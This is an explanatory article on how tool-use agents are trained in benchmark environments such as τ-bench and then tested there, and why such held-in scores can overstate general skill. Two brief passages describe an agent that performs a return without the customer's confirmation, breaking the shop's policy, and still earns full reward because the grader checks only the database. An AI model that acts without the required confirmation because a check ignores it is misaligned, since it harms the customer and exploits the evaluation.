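# Testing Tool-Use Agents in the Environment They Were Trained In

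## Tool-use agents, their environments and their test scores

A tool-use agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling functions, known as tools, and reading what they return. The tools might search a flight database, refund an order or edit a file. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with simulated tools and an automatic grader. Developers can also train agents on simulated tools, and the most convenient ones are often the benchmark's own. If they use those, the agent is tested on tools it has already used in training, and its score may reflect skill with those particular tools more than with tools in general.

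### One request, from first message to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates an online shop in which an agent answers customers. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. A second language model plays Mei from a written instruction that the agent never sees.

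The agent's prompt contains the shop's policy, a set of rules in plain text. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. The agent also receives a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, its purpose, and its parameters with their types. The schema for `return_delivered_order_items`, for instance, has parameters for an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, point out that schemas with only names, descriptions and parameters do not separately mark which calls the model can undo.

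To help Mei, the agent first looks up her account and reads her order. These calls query the shop's database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can reach only through its tools. Each result enters the conversation as text. The agent works out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, gives Mei both figures and asks her to confirm the return. Once she agrees, it calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. An ordinary Python function executes the call and changes the order's status in the database to "return requested".

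When Mei has nothing more to ask, the conversation ends and the grader runs. It compares the final database with the one the correct action would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. If both checks pass, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. The agent can word its replies as it likes and look up any number of records, since lookups don't change the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking Mei first and still score 1.

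The environment consists of the tools, the database, the policy, the simulated customer and the grader. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, calls and results. A domain is one subject area within a benchmark, with its own tools and rules. τ-bench began with two domains, retail and airline. The interface is the part of the environment through which the agent acts, made up of the tool names, call formats and descriptions. It does not include what the tools do. For example, renaming the return tool to `process_refund` without changing its code would change the interface but not how the shop works.

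Only Mei's instruction and the expected answer are specific to her task. All 115 tasks in the retail domain share the same database, 15 tools and policy.

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, write the loop compactly. At step *t* the agent has the request $x$, the tool schemas $\mathcal{T}_t$ and the visible part of the history so far, $V(H_{<t})$, and it draws its next action $a_t$ from a probability distribution:

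$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{T}_t, V(H_{<t}))$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The environment executes the action, returns an observation and updates its state. This cycle repeats until the attempt ends and a checker scores it 0 or 1.

A benchmark score is usually the average of these outcomes over all tasks. Because a customer-service agent has to be dependable, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, the task contributes 6/8 to pass^1, the plain success rate, and 15/28 to pass^2, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain no failure.

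### Learning from trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from recorded trajectories, often a stronger model's, and trains the agent to reproduce the assistant's side of them. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token $y_u$ that the recorded assistant produced after the history $h_u$, training raises the probability that the agent would produce it too, by minimising the average

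$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid h_u)$$

over the *N* tokens to be learned. The customer's messages and the tool results serve only as context. Hu and colleagues leave out some of the assistant's actions as well, such as a call containing an identifier that the recording model knew but that never appeared in the visible conversation. A student that imitated such a call would be learning to produce a number it had no way of knowing. The tokens that remain include exact tool names and argument formats along with the decisions behind them, and the formula makes no distinction between the two.

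In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of the actions in attempts that earned a high reward. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about seven billion weights with group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended on the final answer and on correctly formatted output, and a failed tool call returned only a basic error code. RL needs no recorded demonstrations, but the tools have to run throughout training because every new attempt produces new calls.

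Both methods need many tasks with answers that a program can check. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on between 11,600 and 19,900 trajectories, while the original τ-bench has 165 tasks. Writing tasks by hand is slow. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues revised each customer instruction until it allowed only one correct final database, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to catch ambiguities. People also could not grade each of the many thousands of attempts in an RL run, but a program can if it controls the starting state, executes the calls and inspects the result.

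Setting up such an environment takes work, but adding more tasks then takes little. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a phone-support domain from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault comes with functions that create it, repair it and check the repair. Their generator combined faults from 15 groups to produce 2,285 tasks. A developer who needs training tasks therefore has good reason to use an existing environment, and the best-known ones are benchmarks.

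### What a split by task leaves shared

Machine-learning researchers divide their examples into a training set and a test set because a model can memorise the answers to all its training examples. It would then score perfectly on those examples but might fail on new ones. The test set shows whether the model learned a pattern that also applies to examples it was not trained on. If both sets come from the same source, the test score estimates performance on further examples from that source, but does not directly measure performance on examples from other sources.

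Agent studies usually separate training data from test data by task. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an agent should consult a stronger model, uses 20 tasks from the official training split of the phone-support domain and tests on all 40 tasks of the official test split. The researchers compared task identifiers and found no overlap between the two sets, which makes the split task-disjoint. But all 60 tasks involve the same support tools, policy and simulated phone. They also share a customer database that, according to Barres and colleagues, contains only five plans, nine lines and four customers.

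A held-in evaluation tests an agent in an environment that also supplied training tasks. It can detect an agent that only memorised answers, but it cannot distinguish an agent that reads a schema and works out how to use the tool from one that remembers how that tool behaves, because both would pass. Lv and colleagues use "static world assumption" to mean the premise that tools, schemas and interaction logic stay the same between training and use. They note that, outside benchmarks, providers retire services and change schemas, and users make ambiguous requests.

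Contamination in the narrow sense is a different fault, in which test items get into the training data. The *TAU-bench Airline* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run at Princeton, describes a closely related case. One agent used a file of demonstrations that contained examples from the test set, and the maintainers removed its results in December 2025. The agent saw the test material in its demonstrations rather than in training, but this spoiled its score in the same way. Hu and colleagues disclose such an overlap by labelling their own τ-bench airline scores as a seen-task setting, so that nobody mistakes them for scores on new tasks.

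A developer can delete leaked items and train again, but that doesn't fix a shared environment, because the overlap is in the tools, rules and records behind every task. *SCALECUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, includes an audit of its training data for leakage. The audit counts a generated training task as leakage if the task copies a benchmark task's objective or its judge (the code that grades it), but not if the two only share a seed environment. This is a sensible definition of leakage, though a training set could pass such an audit and still share every tool with the test.

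### The benchmarks that recur

The AI company Sierra maintains the τ-bench family, which began in 2024 with the retail and airline domains. τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and added telecom, a phone-support domain where the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. It adds voice conversations and a banking domain with 698 internal documents, and corrects the three older domains, according to Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*. Many banking tools are missing from the agent's initial list. The agent has to find such a tool in the documents and unlock it before calling it, according to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation.

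The version of τ-bench behind a score matters. HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline domain lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by testing a narrower skill, writing the correct call from a request and some function descriptions. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks the syntactic structure of such calls, a method that scales to thousands of functions, and also tests whether a model abstains when it should. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations in September 2024. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format in July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the Berkeley team's code page. It is the latest version the team lists on its package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling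 Leaderboard (BFCL)*, where the newest release dates from March 2026.

BFCL's multi-turn part most resembles τ-bench. It has 800 tasks, according to *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), with 200 in each of four categories: basic, long context, missing functions and missing parameters. According to *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), the basic tasks cover a file system, vehicle controls, a trading account and travel booking, and the grader checks the state that results from the calls. *SEAL* (2026), which adapts the training interface while it trains the agent, trains on half of BFCL version 3's multi-turn tasks and tests on the other half. For a harder check, it also tests on version 4's web-search and memory tasks, which are of a kind that training did not include.

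ALFWorld is a text-based household simulator. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands to open drawers, pick things up or heat food until it completes a chore. The benchmark has "seen" and "unseen" test splits, and *EnvHarness* (2026) explains that they differ in whether the task's arrangement of objects and receptacles appeared in training. Both splits use the same kinds of command.

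WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The agent receives a written request for a product, searches, clicks through pages and buys something, and its reward depends on how well the purchase fits the request. *Harness-R1* (2026) keeps tasks 0 to 499 for testing and uses 5,190 others for RL, so it trains and tests the agent on the same site.

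## How training and test tasks come from the same tools

To train on a benchmark, a developer can set some of its tasks aside, as *Harness-R1* does with WebShop. τ-bench has too few tasks to spare, so developers generate new ones. Generating them requires tools, a policy and customer data, all of which are already in the benchmark's code.

### APIGen-MT: new tasks from the benchmark's code

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at Salesforce that generates a blueprint for each task before generating the conversation. The researchers chose this order because a single error can ruin a long conversation and each turn depends on what earlier tool calls returned. A blueprint consists of the customer's instruction, the correct tool calls and any information the customer should receive. Mei Davis's task in τ-bench has the same parts.

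The pipeline takes its tools from τ-bench's two original domains. They are Python functions, 15 that only read data and 13 that change it. The pipeline arranges them in a graph, with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output can supply the second tool's input and the policy allows both in the same task. For example, an order lookup returns the item numbers that the return tool needs. A random walk along the arrows picks tools that make sense together.

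The pipeline then samples policy rules, records from the domain's data, a description of a customer's personality and a few example tasks. It puts these in a prompt, which a language model uses to draft the blueprint.

A program then checks the draft's format and runs its calls in the τ-bench environment, recording how the database changes. It also applies tests that Prabhakar and colleagues wrote in Python from the domain's policy. These can catch a call that would be allowed on its own but breaks a rule after an earlier call. Because the calls have to run, a usable blueprint must refer to tools that τ-bench has, and a cancellation changes the database only if the order is in it.

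Drafts that pass go to a panel of language models. Each model answers yes or no on whether the calls carry out the instruction, whether the task is complete, whether the customer gets the information requested and whether the scenario is interesting. The majority decides. If a draft fails, the drafting model receives a summary of the criticism and tries again, up to three times for retail tasks and five for airline tasks. With this feedback, 70% of the tasks succeeded, compared with 28% without it.

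Long tasks are hard to draft all at once, so the pipeline also combines short ones. It takes approved tasks that share a customer personality, joins their calls in sequence and has a model write one instruction that covers them all. Then it repeats the policy tests, because the combined calls might both return and cancel the same order.

Once the blueprints are finished, the pipeline simulates the conversations. One language model plays the customer and sees the instruction but not the tools. GPT-4o plays the agent, and its calls run in the τ-bench environment. A program then compares the final database and the agent's answers with the blueprint, much as τ-bench's own grader would. The pipeline attempts each task up to three times and keeps every distinct success. Prabhakar and colleagues report a 67% success rate for this stage and an average of seven tool calls per trajectory.

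Salesforce published 5,000 of these trajectories, about 1,500 from the airline domain and 3,500 from retail. At seven calls each, they contain roughly 35,000 calls to 28 tools, or more than 1,000 per tool on average. An agent fine-tuned on them gets practice with the benchmark's tools, even if no test task is among them.

Prabhakar and colleagues trained the Salesforce models on τ-bench material, single-turn function-calling data, and agent data from other domains, so the training also included tools from outside the benchmark.

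### Simia: the same schemas without the environment

The APIGen-MT pipeline has to run τ-bench's code thousands of times. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) remove that step in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. In their pipeline, Simia, a language model writes whole trajectories, including the results the tools would have returned. For τ-bench, they started from the 5,000 APIGen-MT trajectories, which they describe as "in distribution" with the benchmark, and generated 90,000 more.

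A language model first discards seed trajectories with unfinished tasks, inconsistent reasoning or faulty formatting. Simia then builds a prompt from the tool specifications, the policy rules, the required format and one seed trajectory. The prompt includes instructions to create a completely new scenario about as long as the seed and to use only the listed tools. GPT-5 or o4-mini then generates a complete conversation in a single response.

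Finally, a program repairs broken syntax and removes conversations that call unlisted tools. It also edits the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, to match the environment where the agent will work.

τ-bench's functions never run, so the simulating model has to make up what they return. In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent requests the profile of a customer with the ID `nina_cho_7712`. The seed trajectory contains no such lookup. The simulating model reasons that it can fill the gap with plausible data, and it invents an email address, a New York street address and a date of birth. The call still has τ-bench's name, `get_user_details`, and still takes a user ID.

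The published Simia trajectories also mix invented details with material from the benchmark. In one, a customer wants to cancel order #P8842110, which is invented, since order numbers in the seed data begin with W. The retail policy and the tool list in the prompt come from the benchmark. The published APIGen-MT and Simia datasets each contain only two different system prompts, one for each domain, even though the Simia set is many times larger. The additional trajectories gave the agent more customers and requests, but no new environments.

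*Gecko* (2026), a study of simulated tools, explains why the records are hard to keep faithful. A model that simulates a database lookup must also simulate the hidden database, and its version can drift far from the real one. About half of the tools in τ²-bench are lookups (6 of 13 in retail and 6 of 12 in airline). A schema, by contrast, is a short text that a developer can paste into a prompt unchanged.

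Li and colleagues' method, Simia, is environment-agnostic, as they call it, in the sense that it needs neither the environment's code nor its database. But an agent trained on Simia's data has still practised with τ-bench's tools under τ-bench's rules. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), which derives its own training tools from ordinary text, classifies both the APIGen-MT and Simia data as in-domain for τ-bench.

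Simia uses other benchmarks in a similar way. Li and colleagues expanded 668 trajectories from an earlier collection, 351 of them from WebShop, into 15,000. They also expanded 76 tasks from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, into 30,000 trajectories. The OfficeBench test tasks are harder than these seed tasks because they involve two or three applications instead of one, but the agent works with the same office software in both.

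The reinforcement-learning version replaces even more of the environment. During training, o4-mini simulates both the customer and the tools, then gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Its prompt contains a reference trajectory from the APIGen-MT data. If the agent makes a call whose result appears in that trajectory, o4-mini should reuse the result, and otherwise it should invent one. Some real τ-bench records can therefore reach the agent through o4-mini's prompt.

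Overlap can pass from one dataset to the next this way. A developer who trains an agent on the Simia trajectories is also training it on τ-bench's schemas, even if they never open τ-bench's code.

### The layers that training and test can share

The table below lists kinds of overlap from narrowest to broadest. Its last column includes only lessons that would fail in a different environment. An agent can also learn useful habits from every layer, such as asking for confirmation before changing an order.

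| Layer | What training and test have in common | What an agent could learn that fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task instance | The same request with the same correct outcome | The answer itself, such as which order to cancel |
| Task template | The same kind of request with different names and numbers | A fixed sequence of calls, repeated even when a new case needs another step |
| Database records | The same customers, orders and products | Particular IDs and prices, or the belief that every order number begins with W |
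| Tool schemas and rules | The same tool names, parameters and policy | Calls written from memory, and one shop's rules applied to another shop |
| Simulated user and grader | The same model playing the customer and the same method of scoring | Reliance on how that model phrases requests, and neglect of steps the grader does not check |

The seen-task airline results from Hu and colleagues belong in the top row because their training data reuse the domain's 50 public tasks. APIGen-MT writes new requests but takes its records, schemas and rules from the benchmark. The Simia conversations use the same schemas and rules, but many of their records are invented. Training and test data can therefore overlap in a broad layer without overlapping in the narrower ones.

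*Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of training with less cooperative simulated customers, is an example of the bottom row. It takes 80 training tasks and 34 evaluation tasks from τ²-bench's retail domain. The model gpt-oss-120b plays the customer, and the benchmark's database check supplies the reward. This reward gives the agent no direct incentive to do anything the check ignores, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

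The simulated customer can also link training to the test indirectly. During data collection, Prabhakar and colleagues had the customer model write four candidate replies and pick the best, to keep it from straying from its instruction. They confirmed on τ-bench's test set that this worked. With GPT-4o as the agent in the retail domain, the variance of the success rate across five trials fell from 11.1 to 2.6. The agent learned no answers from this, but the developers used the test tasks to validate part of their training pipeline.

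Broad overlap affects more of the score than narrow overlap, but it is harder to notice. An agent that has memorised how the order lookup works has an advantage on every task that involves an order, while one that has memorised the outcome of a single task can improve its result only on that task.

### One test task and three training tasks

The following invented example uses the cancellation rule from τ-bench's retail domain to show how the layers separate. The shop cancels an order only if it is still pending and the customer either no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake. The tool `cancel_pending_order` takes the order number and the reason for cancelling.

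In the test task, a customer named Lena Ortiz wants to cancel her order for a desk lamp she no longer needs. The agent has to find her account, read the order and check that it is still pending. It then asks her to confirm and calls the tool with the order number and the reason "no longer needed".

Now suppose the training set contains another request from Lena, to cancel a kettle that she ordered by mistake. This task has its own identifier and correct outcome, but it shares everything else with the test: the template, her customer record, the tools, the policy, the simulated customer and the grader. An agent could learn the whole sequence of calls from it and would need to change only the order number and the reason in the test. It could also learn bad habits that the test would not reveal, such as skipping the search for Lena's account because it remembers her user ID, or not checking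 the order's status because the kettle and the lamp are both pending.

A second developer trains instead on a conversation written by a language model, as in Simia. In it, Omar Haddad, a customer who appears in no database, wants to exchange boots for a larger size. The template and records are now different, but the tools and policy are still those of the retail domain. The prompt includes the cancellation tool, but the agent gets no practice in calling it because Omar never cancels anything. The agent does practise the account search and order lookup, which it needs for Lena's lamp, and it learns how this shop identifies customers and what its order records look like.

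A third developer builds a new environment for a gym. A member wants to leave, and the agent calls `end_membership` with a member number and an end date. The gym accepts any reason but requires 30 days' notice. The same language model plays the member, and the grader again compares databases. From this task the agent can learn to look up a record, apply a written rule and ask before it makes a change, but it can't learn which reasons the online shop accepts. It may also get used to how the model playing the member answers questions.

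Comparing task identifiers would find no test tasks in any of the three training sets. At test time, the agent trained in the gym has to read the shop's policy and the tool's schema to learn that it must give one of two reasons. The agent that practised on Lena's kettle order can write the call from memory. Both agents score 1 if they cancel the lamp order correctly.

### Why developers reuse benchmark environments

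Training and test tasks come from the same tools mainly because new domains are expensive to build. Each one needs tools that work when the agent calls them, a consistent database and a policy that fits both. Li and colleagues argue that the engineering this takes makes it impractical to cover a broad range of domains. For reinforcement learning, each domain also needs its own reward function. Buying or collecting conversations instead is also difficult. Prabhakar and colleagues found that public text contains few good examples of agents at work, and that gathering and labelling them by hand costs too much.

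A benchmark's designers have already built an environment and usually publish the code. τ-bench, for example, includes working functions, full databases and policies in plain English. Its designers have also debugged many of the tasks, which matters because an agent would learn something false from an error in the environment. Prabhakar and colleagues call τ-bench an "ideal testbed" for their method because it combines realistic domains, executable tools and specific policies. They need the tools for their execution checks and the written rules for their policy tests.

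The grader is just as valuable. Hu and colleagues had one model write requests with matching starting states and a second carry them out in the benchmarks' own environments. The built-in checkers determined which attempts had succeeded. After further checks on individual decisions, they had 34,772 usable trajectories. A developer without such a grader might have to let a language model judge success, as Simia does in reinforcement learning, and accept its mistakes.

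Developers who intend to report a τ-bench score also have an incentive to train their models on similar tasks. Both APIGen-MT and Simia raised their models' scores on the τ-bench family of benchmarks. Prabhakar and colleagues openly present their dataset as a case study on τ-bench, and Li and colleagues name the seeds they started from.

However, Simia weakens the argument from cost because its prompt needs a tool list, a policy and a sample trajectory, but no working code. The developer could supply a different shop's tool schemas, or invent them, but would still need sample conversations. Li and colleagues used only 76 for OfficeBench, and they describe domains with different tool schemas as an important extension of their work.

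## What a score from the training environment can and cannot show

Suppose a developer trains an agent on an online shop's tools, and its success rate on new tasks in that shop rises from 40% to 70%. The agent has improved at that shop's tasks, but the score does not show how much of the gain it would keep in another shop or in a clinic's booking system.

### The two parts of a gain

Let $S_0(E)$ be the base model's success rate in the training environment $E$, and $S_1(E)$ the same model's success rate after training. The gain is

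$$G(E) = S_1(E) - S_0(E) = C + L$$

$C$ is the part that would carry over to another environment. It might come from a habit of reading a record before changing it. $L$ is the local part, which the agent would lose there. It might come from remembered tool names or a rule that only this shop has.

The test measures only the sum of $C$ and $L$. A gain of 30 points fits $C = 25$ and $L = 5$ as well as $C = 5$ and $L = 25$. Adding more tasks from the same shop would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but would not show how it is split. If the training makes the agent worse elsewhere, $C$ is negative and $L$ is larger than the whole gain. The size of $C$ also depends on the other environment, since a second clothes shop has more in common with the first than a clinic does.

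Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* about agents trained on recorded trajectories. They distinguish semantic learning, in which an agent learns what its tools do, from interface shortcuts, in which it reproduces the names and call patterns in its training data. Both raise the score on the original interface. The local part $L$ is broader than interface shortcuts, because an agent can understand every tool and still apply one shop's refund rule at another.

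Keeping some tasks out of training does not solve the problem. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks and tested it on 40 others from the same collection. They treat this test as a "pipeline check", which can confirm that training worked but not that the skill transfers, because the two sets share features such as tool schemas and task templates. The model's score rose by 17.5 points on the 40 tasks and by 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. But the difference does not measure $L$, because the outside benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject.

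### Comparing two drops

To get closer to $L$, a researcher can change the environment and keep the tasks. Let $E'$ be a copy of the shop in which the tools have new names but work as before. The base model and the trained model both attempt the same tasks in both versions. The trained model's excess drop is

$$X = [S_1(E) - S_1(E')] - [S_0(E) - S_0(E')]$$

The first bracket is the trained model's drop and the second is the base model's. The base model has had no extra practice with the old names, so its drop gives an estimate of how much harder the new version is. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. Rearranging the terms gives

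$$X = G(E) - G(E')$$

The excess drop is therefore the part of the gain that disappears when the environment changes, and $G(E')$ is the part that remains. If the change removed every local advantage and did nothing else, $X$ would equal $L$. Renaming the tools leaves the shop's rules, records and grader in place, so it shows only how much of the gain depended on the names.

The comparison also leaves out anything the base model already knew. If the benchmark's code was in the base model's original training text, both models may rely on the old names, and subtracting one model's drop from the other's cancels out the reliance they share.

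One of the three most important assumptions is that the change makes the tasks harder by the same number of points for the trained and untrained models. Gu and colleagues use untrained models to check whether their new action names add difficulty. In most environments, the untrained models' scores changed only slightly, or rose in some cases and fell in others. In a few, such as the crafting game TextCraft, both trained and untrained models did much worse, so the new version itself was probably harder.

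A change that reduces both models' scores by the same proportion can still produce an excess drop. If new names made every model fail a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise solve, a trained model would fall from 80% to 72% and its base model from 20% to 18%. The excess drop would be six points, even though both models kept 90% of their successes. Reporting the proportion of successes each model keeps, alongside the drop in points, would make this visible.

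The tasks also need to be neither too hard nor too easy for either model. The untrained Gemma3-4B solved only 7.5% of the household tasks in ALFWorld when Gu and colleagues tested it with the original action names, so its score could not have dropped by more than 7.5 points, however difficult the new names were. If both models solve nearly every task in both versions, the excess drop will be close to zero whatever the trained model relies on.

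Finally, the models need the same prompts, simulated customer and number of attempts. If a prompt includes worked examples that still use the old tool names, a model that follows the examples will call tools that no longer exist, and its failures will look like a habit from training.

### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers start from the same base model. One trains model A on trajectories from the shop, and the other trains model B on several unrelated environments. A researcher tests the base model, model A and model B in the original shop and in a copy with renamed tools.

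| Model | Original shop | Renamed tools | Drop (points) | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 38% | 2 | – |
| A, trained in the shop | 70% | 48% | 22 | 20 |
| B, trained elsewhere | 62% | 58% | 4 | 2 |

A beats B by eight points in the original shop but loses by ten with the new names, because A keeps only 10 of the 30 points it gained from training, while B keeps 20 of its 22. A leaderboard that used only the original shop would rank A first, and a reader might conclude that A's training was the better way to teach tool use.

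Training helped A with the renamed tools, since A still beats the base model by ten points. A trained model can also score lower than its base model, as Gu and colleagues found in ALFWorld for both Qwen3 models they trained.

### How far chance can move a score

Small test sets make all of these comparisons uncertain. If an agent succeeds on a proportion $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

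$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the agent would have over a very large number of similar tasks. The formula assumes that the $n$ tasks are an independent random sample from that larger pool.

For an agent that solves half of 20 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/20} = 0.112$, or 11.2 percentage points. With 40 tasks it is $\sqrt{0.25/40} = 0.079$, or 7.9 points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 50% is compatible with true rates from about 28% to 72% on 20 tasks, and from about 34% to 66% on 40. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For an agent that fails all 20 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate could be above zero.

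Forty tasks is a realistic test size. The official test split in τ²-bench's phone-support domain has 40 tasks, and so does the test that Mehta and colleagues held out. Their model went from 4 successes to 11, a rise of 17.5 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 points, roughly half the rise. Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran the full training only once, so they present their scores as descriptive.

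An excess drop is harder to measure because it combines four success rates, each with its own error. If the samples are independent, the squared standard errors add. With 40 tasks per rate, model A's 20-point excess drop would have a standard error of about 15 points, which is too large to rule out chance. Reducing the standard error to five points would take about 370 tasks per rate. Using the same tasks for all four rates usually helps, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out.

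### When the training environment is the right test

A firm that plans to use an agent only with the firm's own tools may not care about separating $C$ from $L$. An agent that has memorized the firm's order system is useful to it. The firm wants to know how often the agent will succeed on new requests in that system, and a test on new tasks there measures this.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, with 240 tasks in 24 groups, covering work such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has one business environment, such as a medical-records system, with five training tasks and five test tasks. The test tasks depend on internal company rules that a model could not know in advance. For example, one company might prioritize customers with sponsor status, while another excludes customers on a blacklist.

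Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. A test task might require both the priority rule and the blacklist rule when no training task used them together. An agent has to remember what it learned about the company, but it can't succeed by repeating a training answer. The benchmark is meant to measure this knowledge of one environment, so its scores would overstate how well an agent uses tools in general.

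The agents in these experiments learn without any change to their weights. Each studies the five training tasks and writes a text file of rules and procedures, which a fresh copy of the agent reads before the test. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of help during training: the correct answers, scores for the agent's own attempts, or only the questions. Every agent improved with every kind of help, by between 2.59 and 16.44 points, and the correct answers helped most. The largest gain raised a score from 50.63% to 67.07%. A model that received all the hidden rules, along with the training questions and answers, scored 91.6%, so the agents had missed or misapplied many of the rules.

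The size of these gains partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They looked for groups of tasks in which a trial agent improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying the training tasks, and rejected groups whose rules were too easy or impossible to learn. The results therefore show that agents can learn a company's rules from a few examples, but not how much a typical company would gain.

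A smaller experiment tested whether the notes helped at other companies. The researchers took one group each from customer management, business operations and finance, and tested the notes from each group on all three. Notes written from correct answers improved the score in their own group every time, but lowered it in five of the six pairings with a different group, by up to five points. $C$ was negative in those five pairings. Notes written from scored attempts were less specialised. They helped in three of the six pairings, and the worst loss was one point. Each result comes from only five test tasks, each run three times, so the individual figures are rough.

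The agent's losses in other environments would not matter to a firm unless it bought new software or changed its policy. The agent's test score would then no longer measure how well it does the work it has to do.

Whether a score is inflated therefore depends on what someone uses it to claim. If a developer uses the gain in $E$ as evidence about the gain in a target environment $T$, the inflation is $G(E) - G(T)$, which is zero when $T$ is the training environment itself. Model A's 30-point gain is accurate for the original shop but overstates its gain with renamed tools by 20 points. Its gain in a clinic is still unknown.

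### Comparing models with unequal preparation

Leaderboards are used to support a different claim, that one model is better than another. They can mislead even if every score is accurate, because some models may have been prepared more for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt study this problem in ordinary question-answering benchmarks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test when preparing a model, such as adding multiple-choice questions to its training text. They do not regard this as cheating and doubt that anyone could effectively detect or ban it.

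One study compared 56 base models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 outscored older models that had used the same amount of computation in pretraining, by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap between them disappeared. Rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21.

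A little algebra shows why equal training can help. Treat each score as general ability $Q$ plus familiarity with the test $F$. The difference between models A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + (F_A - F_B)$$

If every model practises until further practice no longer helps, the familiarity terms become equal and the second bracket disappears. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this assumption. If it does not hold, a model that had already practised could keep its lead.

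Two further experiments support their explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and training all of the older models further removed it. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the standard format, a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage. They had a large advantage when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one. The newer models were better at multiple choice, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain their advantage because the questions were the same in both formats.

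On five harder benchmarks, training on the same practice data reduced the newer models' advantage, but a significant gap remained on MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The newer models may be better at these, or the practice data may have been too different from the test. There is some evidence of a mismatch for MMLU Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. When the researchers cut the options to four, the gap after training was no longer significant.

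In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. They say that the score after equal training measures a model's potential, while the ordinary score measures how ready it is for use now.

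Equal training could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which developers can pay for extra practice on the test task. If overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth, some developer always has a reason to change how much practice it buys, so the game has no stable outcome. If the organiser first gives every model enough practice, further gains in this game become so expensive that no developer pays for more, and the models rank by underlying quality.

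The proof assumes that practice has diminishing returns and that a single number can represent a model's quality on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. From fitted curves for one model family, they estimate that 18 extra training steps could change the ranking at first, but that it would take 384,668 after every model had received 3,000 steps.

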